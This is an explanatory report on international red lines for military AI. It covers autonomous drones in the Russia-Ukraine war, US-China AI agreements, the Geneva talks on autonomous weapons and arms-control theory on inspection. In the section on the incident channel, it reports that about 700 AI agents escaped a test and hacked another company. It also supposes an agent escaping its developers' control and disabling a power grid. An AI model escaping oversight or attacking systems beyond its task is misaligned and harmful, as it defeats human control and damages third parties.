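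The Brookings and Tsinghua teams ran into this difficulty early and compiled parallel American and Chinese glossaries, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Parallel definitions help negotiators notice a disagreement, but a red line needs a single definition that both sides accept.

### Testing one sentence

Most governments could probably sign a rule that "no AI may launch a major military action", but what it banned would depend on how they defined "launch" and "major". "Launch" might mean switching a system on, choosing a target or firing, and "major" might refer to the forces involved, the damage or the political consequences.

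Many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war guide themselves over the last 500 metres. The rule allows this, because a person sent the drone and a single drone is hardly a major action. For the same reasons, it would also allow a drone to find and kill a target on its own. Two thousand such drones in one night would be a major action, but a general would have ordered the attack, so the rule would probably allow that too.

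A missile defence system fires automatically because waiting for a person to decide could mean being hit. Destroying one incoming missile seems minor, but mistakenly shooting down a crewed bomber during a crisis could start a war. The army would not know whether the system had broken the rule until it saw what the system had hit.

**A commander spends only seconds approving each target that software selects.** At ten seconds each, one commander could approve 360 targets in an hour. That would be a major operation planned mostly by software, but the rule would still allow it because a person approved every strike.

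**A cyber defence responds by itself.** Jiang describes a defensive AI that responds to suspicious activity, and another country that mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. If the response only blocks traffic, the rule hardly applies. If it disables a power grid, the rule seems to forbid it, but the government could say that an official "launched" the response months earlier by turning the system on.

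The rule therefore permits nearly everything that armies now do. A narrower draft could concentrate on who approves the target:

> A person must approve the target, with enough time and information to refuse, before an AI-guided weapon strikes or an AI-enabled cyber operation damages another state's systems. A weapon may intercept incoming missiles, shells and uncrewed aircraft without this approval.

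| Case | The short rule | The narrower draft |
|---|---|---|
| Drone guiding itself over the last 500 metres | Allowed | Allowed if it attacks only the target its operator approved |
| Automatic missile defence | Unclear until it hits something important | Allowed against missiles and drones, forbidden against crewed aircraft |
| Commander approving targets in seconds | Allowed | Forbidden if approval is a formality, though "enough time" is open to dispute |
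| Automated cyber response | Depends on "major" and "launch" | Blocking an intruder is allowed, but a damaging counterattack needs approval |

The draft settles the first case and most of the second and fourth, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the commander. Negotiators could replace "enough time" with a fixed minimum, such as one minute for each target. That would be clearer but crude, because a minute may be plenty for a lone tank in a desert but far too little for an apartment building.

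The draft also does not restrict how software selects the targets it proposes, and it allows a state to hide code in a rival's power grid as long as the code has not yet done damage. The words "AI-guided" keep the draft from banning most landmines, which explode without anyone approving the victim, but because the draft does not define AI, a state could claim that its targeting program is too simple to count.

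Armies would have to give up much more under this draft than under the short rule. It forbids drones that search for targets after losing contact with their operators, and both Russia and Ukraine are testing such drones. Negotiators could make the draft easier to accept by letting an operator approve an area instead of a particular target, but then a single approval might cover a whole valley.

### Have armies in Ukraine already crossed these lines?

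The earliest reported killings in this war by drones that chose their own targets come from a Ukrainian test in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who supplied the technology, told New Scientist that a unit near Chasiv Yar sent ten quadcopters towards the front. They flew three to five kilometres, then entered a "Terminator mode", in which AI searched for targets and attacked them with no link to an operator. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* relays his account that piloted drones later found that the targets included a couple of soldiers and a truck. Nobody filmed the attacks, so the unit inferred that the quadcopters had killed the soldiers. HuffPost Greece also mentions 2023 reports that Ukrainian drones had found and struck vehicles without human help, but those reports included no deaths.

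Kokhanovskyy did not supervise the test himself, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He said that Ukraine never adopted the method more widely. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. The prohibition presumably applies to choosing the target, since AI steers many drones through that stage.

The evidence is better for the Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station, and one exploded nearby, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, lists Ukrainian investigators' reasons for believing that the drones chose their own targets. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and they sent no radio signals. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer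 in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could examine its terrain images and the code for the kinds of targets it was trained to recognise.

This evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article did not show the one that killed the three people. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia confirmed the photographed modules were its own.

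Russian operators chose the petrol station, and the drone then selected something to hit there, probably propane tanks. On the way, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a flying error, which could also have happened if an operator had chosen the exact tank.

Whether this strike crossed a red line depends on the wording. The short rule about "major military action" would not cover it. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably not cover it either, because the drone was looking for tanks of gas. The narrower draft would forbid the strike if "target" means a particular tank, but would allow it if the whole petrol station counts as the target. The second part of the Red Cross proposal fits the strike best, since a petrol station is not military by nature and this one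 stood among civilians. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the 2024 test would clearly have broken the ban on targeting people.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes another Russian drone, the V2U, which lacks the parts an operator would need to control it and appears to select targets independently. Russian forces used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Fedorov has said that Ukraine tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

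These drones are still the exception. Meduza reported that, as of August 2026, armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen. A ban on machines choosing targets would therefore stop something both armies are trying out but do not yet depend on. That may change. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, expects Russia's long-range Shahed drones to start identifying targets with AI, and he thinks jamming will push Ukraine to look for a similar solution.

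### Regulation instead of prohibition

Some writers would regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them, partly because they think the weapons could spare civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* argues that responsible governments will use these weapons to protect their own troops and strike military targets more precisely. The only use it would prohibit is against non-combatants. International law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so this red line would add little unless it came with the shared standards and investigations that the article also recommends.

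Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”* reports that self-targeting drones can hunt objects more precisely than a human pilot could, while opponents fear that they will make more mistakes. Both may be true, since a drone could hit a propane tank accurately without detecting the people sheltering beside it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan, 2025) also warns that weapons which use AI for targeting may be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings.

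Autonomous weapons should be compared with what human operators actually do, which is often terrible. Mother Jones cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Those strikes include some by semi-autonomous drones, so the figure doesn't show whether people or machines do more harm. But it does suggest that keeping a person at the controls is not enough to protect civilians.

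Gerald Mako argues in Small Wars Journal that adversaries might ignore or get around a total ban. He wants the United States to promote international standards for testing and accountability while keeping human judgement in lethal decisions. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) also held that a person can and should be accountable for an autonomous weapon, as for any other weapon.

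Armies would give up less under such standards than under a ban, and a careful army would want to test its weapons anyway. But the standards would do little to reassure a state that fears falling behind, because a rival that followed all of them would still have the weapon, and probably a more reliable one. They might also be harder to keep in war than a ban, as conditional rules usually have been, because soldiers could break any of several rules on supervision, location and permitted targets.

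## What have governments agreed so far?

By December 2026, rival governments had adopted very few shared red lines for military AI. The United States and China had promised that people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and an American official had reported a broader promise about military operations. Most governments wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons but had not managed to open negotiations.

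| Step | Who accepted it | Does it bind? | How can others check it? | Known change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear use, November 2024 | United States and China | No | No agreed way | None |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending, without the United States and China | No | No agreed way | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | No | No agreed way | Officials have talked, but the channel had no start date |
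| UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 states | No | It sets no limit to check | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | No, and it is unwritten | No agreed way | None |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | The conference, by consensus | It only gives experts a task | It sets no limit to check | None |

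Armies seldom publish the plans they drop, so "none" means only that no change is publicly known.

### The promise on nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise appeared in a summary of their meeting rather than a treaty, so it binds neither country, and Biden left office two months later.

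The promise probably changed little in practice, which makes it a shallow agreement by Downs and colleagues' measure. American nuclear policy already kept a person involved in such decisions, and a Chinese leader has no obvious reason to hand that power to a machine. The promise may still calm a crisis a little if each side believes it, but the two governments set up no way to verify it.

### The Washington summit

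When Trump visited Beijing in the spring of 2026, he and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety. A week before Xi's return visit in September, Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington". Senior American officials doubted that anyone could credibly verify or enforce an agreement. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist in Washington, said the only dialogue meeting due before the summit now looked "entirely unlikely".

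Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials discussed AI during trade talks just before the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

The summit produced two arrangements, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese summary, which Lonergan quotes, mentioned continuing to exchange views and preventing misuse, and stated that "AI must be kept under human control".

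The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that it also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

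A government can only warn its rival about incidents it knows of. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of this from Hugging Face. Triolo argues that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to their own government, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other.

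Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. It is unclear whether it did. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in a speech that month that Washington had established the dialogue and expected to use it later to compare ways of testing advanced models before their release. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their meeting is a poor substitute for technical staff working out what counts as an incident.

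### What confidence-building measures can do

Lonergan argues that the September arrangements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an unintended war is less likely. The arrangements don't restrain either country's work on AI or alter the balance of power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

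In 1972, after years of dangerous Cold War encounters at sea, the American and Soviet navies set a useful precedent by agreeing on rules for keeping clear of each other's formations and signalling what their ships were about to do. Neither navy gave up any ships, but an American captain who saw a Soviet destroyer turn towards him had a better chance of knowing whether it was attacking.

An incident channel could do something similar for AI. Suppose an agent from an American laboratory escapes its developers' control and disables part of a Chinese power grid. Chinese investigators trace the attack to the United States within an hour, and the army wants to know whether it is the start of a war. If Washington has already called to say what happened, Beijing has at least one innocent explanation to consider.

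In the earlier model of retaliation, a call like this would lower f, the chance that an innocent state sets off retaliation, but would not change d, the chance that a rival notices a real breach. Lowering f helps to sustain a ban. If d is 50% and f is 25%, retaliation must last two periods to deter cheating, but without false alarms one period is enough. So a hotline could make a red line easier to enforce, if the two countries had a red line and some way to notice breaches.

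A guilty government could make the same call, so Washington might need to hand over the agent's activity logs to be believed. China could also learn from those logs how American models break into networks. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its survival depends on how both sides protect sensitive information. The other government also has to answer, which China did not do during the balloon incident.

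Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be about the most that current relations allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes deeper cooperation harder. McGuire still sees some value in a dialogue that helps both governments understand the risks.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The Shenzhen understanding would go further than a hotline, if it exists in the form Bessent described. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He also put it more narrowly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

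The first promise would apply even to a single drone choosing a truck as its target, while the second applies only to something large. As the test of a similar sentence showed, the second could permit nearly everything armies now do.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That sentence doesn't mention armed forces, and it describes what Xi thought the countries should do. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding.

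Both accounts could be accurate, since Xi may have agreed to more in private than Xinhua published. But if a Chinese system started an attack on its own, Washington would have little to cite except an interview with its own Treasury secretary. Beijing could reply that it had endorsed only the general idea of human control, which each government can interpret to suit itself.

American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons was also unwritten, but both countries could see when a satellite had blown up. Neither the United States nor China can easily tell whether a person was involved in the other's decision to launch an attack.

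Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. These positions are compatible, because a ban on one use does not restrict development.

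But speed is also part of military competition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. A strict rule on human involvement would slow both Chinese and American commanders' decisions. Bessent's claim is therefore most plausible if the understanding requires very little.

Liao agrees with the principle but wants governments to work out which decisions must stay with people. He warns that otherwise commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

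### The votes for a treaty

Outside the US-China talks, governments have been more willing to call for rules than to accept them. At the A Coruña summit, 35 states endorsed principles for their own armed forces, and 50 others did not.

On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution urged members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also covers blinding lasers, to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems".

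The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The United States and Russia plainly share an interest in keeping their own options open.

The committee decides by majority, so five opponents could not stop the resolution, but they could ignore it because such resolutions are not binding. The CCW can adopt a binding protocol, but it works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

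### How Geneva lost the word "negotiate"

The CCW has 128 members, including Russia and Ukraine. When they met in Geneva on 16 November, they had three main proposals for what to do about autonomous weapons:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year.
- Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the committee responsible, proposed 15 days a year and a draft protocol by 2028.
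- The United States wanted a non-binding document, with ten days of meetings a year and a first version by the end of 2029.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, gives the fullest account of the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He describes how the treaty's supporters weakened their proposal step by step, from a "protocol" to an instrument with a "presumption" of being a protocol, and then to one with binding and non-binding elements.

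At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and omitted "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

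The mandate therefore requires a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will meet for ten days in each of the next two years and report in 2028. It must recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Since the group also works by consensus, the United States or Russia can block that recommendation.

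Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). There has been some progress, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself, whereas the previous mandate, from 2023, only required them to collect elements that an instrument might contain.

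The conference also endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed in September. According to 日本時事新聞, these define a lethal autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without an operator's intervention. The definition excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and timing. Under these elements, armies should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible, and people cannot transfer responsibility to the machine.

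Most of this describes what careful commanders would do anyway. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the experts had confirmed general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on what to prohibit. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. That is surprising, because such weapons also endanger the army that uses them. States may have worried more about who would decide which weapons were unpredictable than about losing the weapons themselves.

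Supporters could now try to write a treaty outside the CCW so that no opponent could veto it, and Løvold thinks they will have to. Governments wrote the Mine Ban Treaty that way, without Russia, and Russia's neighbours later left it.

日本時事新聞 describes the same danger for Japan, whose government has favoured effective rules over legally binding ones. A treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons. That danger matters less to Ireland and New Zealand, which both helped lead the campaign for a protocol.

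Waiting for everyone is also risky, since armies may depend on these weapons by 2028. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The seven countries wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than discuss them all again first.

### Why the major powers hold back

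The United States objects to a binding treaty partly on practical grounds. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology and tactics change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

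The point about delay is fair, as the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons last adopted a protocol in 2003. But governments can easily abandon a document that is easy to revise, so it would give a nervous rival little reason to disarm, even if it helped a well-meaning army improve its procedures.

Trump's own objection is broader than American officials' doubts about verification. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence. A good inspection system might satisfy the officials, but not someone who opposes international rules on principle.

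Russia has said less about its reasons. Løvold reports that Russia prefers open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines, and that the head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia's use in Ukraine of drones that appear to choose their own targets may partly explain its position.

China presents itself as the more responsible power. In 2021 it warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalation. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). During a debate about AI safety in the United States in September, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But China abstained in October's vote on negotiations.

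American analysts disagree about how much China wants a deal. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing seems more willing to discuss one as it appears to fall behind, and that it has closely watched incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Daniel Remler of CNAS accepts that the Communist Party would hate an AI it could not control, but he considers it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing therefore wants to negotiate a solution, particularly while it believes it is at a disadvantage. Roussel and colleagues' model gives Remler some support, because it shows that the country behind may refuse to stop racing. However, a ban on one battlefield use would still leave China free to race.

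### Britain's proposed compact

Britain wants to take the question to the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he hopes members will sign it at a summit in November 2027.

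*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's four-part plan. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The technology should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

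None of this deals directly with armies. The general principle could cover an autonomous weapon, but the detailed proposals mostly concern the companies that build advanced models. These proposals might help with the red line against AI that escapes human control. They would also provide information that the US-China incident channel lacks, because governments that required developers to report accidents would have more to share.

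Burnham still has to persuade Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If members accepted them, outside experts could examine an AI company's safety work, though getting a foreign inspector into a military command centre would be much harder.

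## Why do rivals resist inspection?

Governments often refuse inspections even when they are complying with an agreement, although inspections could reassure their rivals and let both sides spend less on weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit.

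The usual explanation for the shortage of arms control is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by allowing enough inspection. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch a breach immediately, and neither side would need to trust the other. A full explanation also has to cover why states refuse such inspections.

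### When a deal needs no inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may try to arm while a rival watches it. The rival can reward restraint with a better share of whatever the two states dispute. If it catches the other state arming, it withdraws the reward and may also impose sanctions, build up its own forces or attack. The rival sees a successful attempt to arm at once but may miss a failed one, in which case the state can try again.

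A deal without inspections can hold if the expected loss from being caught is at least the expected gain from arming, less its cost. In slightly simplified notation:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

- λ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that fails.
- S is what the two states together gain from the deal, compared with its collapse. It is the most the rival could offer as a reward, and so the most a cheat could lose.
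- W is what the state would get once it had the new weapon.
- V is what it would get if the deal collapsed before then.
- k is the cost of an attempt.
- δ is how much a point in the next period is worth now. It is less than 1.

Suppose peace gives the two states 100 points to divide. If the deal collapses, they fight or race. The rival then gets 70 points, the state that might arm gets 20, and the other 10 are lost, so S is 10 and V is 20. With the new weapon, the state that might arm would get 80. Each attempt to get the weapon uses up 1 point and has a 10% chance of success. A point in the next period is worth 0.9 points now.

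The expected gain from arming, minus its cost, is 0.9 × 0.1 × (80 − 20) − 1, or 4.4 points. If the rival's spies and satellites detect 30% of failed attempts, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) × 10, or about 3.3 points. Because the gain exceeds the loss, the state would cheat, so the rival offers it nothing. A deal is possible only if the rival can detect at least 43% of failed attempts.

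The required rate of inspection rises if a state can arm quickly or if the weapon would give it a large military advantage. For example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody is supposed to have any.

### What opening up costs

If the state admits inspectors who raise the detection rate to 60%, its expected loss from cheating rises to almost 5.8 points, more than the 4.4 it could gain. The deal then holds, provided the inspectors learn nothing else. Coe and Vaynman show that in this ideal case some level of access would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon, because both sides save the cost of arming and neither becomes weaker.

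Real inspectors also notice where the air defences are and which units are short of fuel. Suppose this information raises the rival's result in a war from 70 points to 78 and cuts the inspected state's from 20 to 12. Secret cheating still isn't worthwhile, but the rival may now prefer to attack. An attack in the next period is worth 0.9 × 78, or 70.2 points, to the rival today. Throwing the inspectors out and arming openly is worth 22.4 points to the inspected state. With the 10 points that the two states share in the current period, before either can break the deal, these options total 102.6 points. Peace is worth only 100, so no division of it would give both sides enough reason to keep the deal.

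If the inspectors had learned less, so that a war would give the rival 73 points and the inspected state 17, the total would be 98.1 and the deal could survive. A workable deal therefore needs enough access to deter cheating but not so much that it invites an attack. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman similarly find that when both states can arm and each can inspect the other, a severe trade-off for either one can prevent a deal.

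The model leaves out false alarms and assumes inspections cost nothing to run. It also assumes each side knows how much the other would lose by allowing inspections, which the United States badly misjudged in Iraq.

### Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Because Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, the United States had good reason to doubt that satellites and spies would find a new one, and only very intrusive inspections could have reassured it.

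But the United States was also helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, so an inspector who questioned its staff about weapons might learn how to reach Saddam.

Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq relies mainly on research by Gregory Koblentz. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq blocked were to sensitive places such as Saddam's palaces and the security office. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

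This is good evidence that Saddam feared inspections for reasons other than hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, is much more debatable. Iraq still hoped to rebuild its programmes, so it had a second reason to dislike permanent inspections. Other scholars doubt that inspectors could ever have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost, but that group searched after the invasion had removed Saddam from power.

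### Battleships between the wars

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think that would matter much.

Armies and air forces were harder to limit. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Allied inspectors had successfully checked such limits in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept the same inspections. Cabinet papers show that the Admiralty feared that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", because some stocks of war material had become dangerously low. If France had learned of the shortages, it might have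 stopped relying on Britain's promise in the Locarno Treaty to help defend it against Germany. The United States feared that inspectors would reveal too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

These documents are strong evidence of what British leaders feared, but they fit the model only loosely because France was Britain's partner. Britain worried less about a French attack than about losing France's confidence. Besides inspection, another obstacle was that France wanted Germany to remain militarily inferior, and German governments had an obvious reason to object to that no matter who did the inspecting.

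### The superpowers

A 1951 CIA study of disarmament proposals noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it asked for extensive inspections and the Soviet Union refused. American officials also privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors in American factories.

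The 1972 interim agreement from the SALT talks needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which could count silos and submarines but not missiles, so the agreement limited launchers. But the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the freeze proposed earlier, which would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required inspections because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night and evade satellites. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Critics objected that this would let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory, and the CIA recommended against any on-site inspections. The final treaty limited permanent monitoring to one missile plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, a scanner could identify banned missiles without revealing the design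 of permitted ones.

The Soviet Union had also changed its mind about inspections. At a 1986 Politburo meeting about inspecting conventional forces in Europe, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that the generals were protecting their reputations more than the country. Coe and Vaynman infer that the leaders now thought inspections were less risky. It is equally possible that Mikhail Gorbachev found the risks easier to accept because he wanted a treaty. Records of internal Soviet discussions are too scarce to show which explanation is right.

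The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all that spending.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

Battleships and aircraft posed different problems for inspectors, and Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), turn such differences into two scales.

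Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the equipment's size and appearance, how its makers develop it, where its users deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. When military and civilian versions look alike, a rival needs closer access to detect a breach of an agreement.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it depends partly on how much the technology costs. When a technology is widely used, inspectors are more likely to discover secrets unrelated to the agreement.

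Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 weapons technologies. Some technologies changed position over time, so the data cover 29 episodes.

| Easy to tell from civilian uses? | Widely used elsewhere? | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | States reached agreements, with various kinds of checking |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | States reached agreements that mostly relied on intelligence or restricted inspections, or the victors of a war imposed limits |
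| No | No | 6 | Three produced agreements, including those on nuclear and chemical weapons with intrusive inspections, and three did not |
| No | Yes | 5 | Only biological weapons produced an agreement, and it has no verification system |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last row the "dead zone". It includes modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration later told Congress that the inspections needed to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk" of disclosing information.

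The scales also offer a different explanation for the success of SALT. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation mattered more than better satellites. Satellites improved at about the same time as the missiles and rockets became easier to tell apart, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

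Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, but they graded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. The evidence for a dead zone also rests on only five episodes. States may refuse to limit a widely used technology because it is too useful to give up, whatever inspectors might learn.

### Where would military AI fall?

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. They can't test this directly with their data, which leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons or form part of them. Their prediction also treats AI as a single technology, whereas rivals would be trying to inspect something more specific.

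Autonomous drones fit the prediction well. Many military drones look like civilian ones, and armies use them for a wide range of missions. A ban on drones that choose their own targets would be even harder to check, because the only forbidden part might be the software. An inspector who could read that software might learn how to fool every drone that runs it.

Nuclear command software is probably the hardest of the three to open to inspection, even though it has no civilian version and nuclear weapons have few missions. A red line would have to separate one military use from another, and software that sorts radar warnings, which most proposals would allow, might closely resemble software that recommends a launch. The integration scale is also misleading here, because it measures how widely a technology is used and not how much harm revealing one secret could do. States let inspectors into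 civilian nuclear plants partly because the plants reveal little about their military forces, whereas inspecting a command system might help an enemy disable the whole arsenal.

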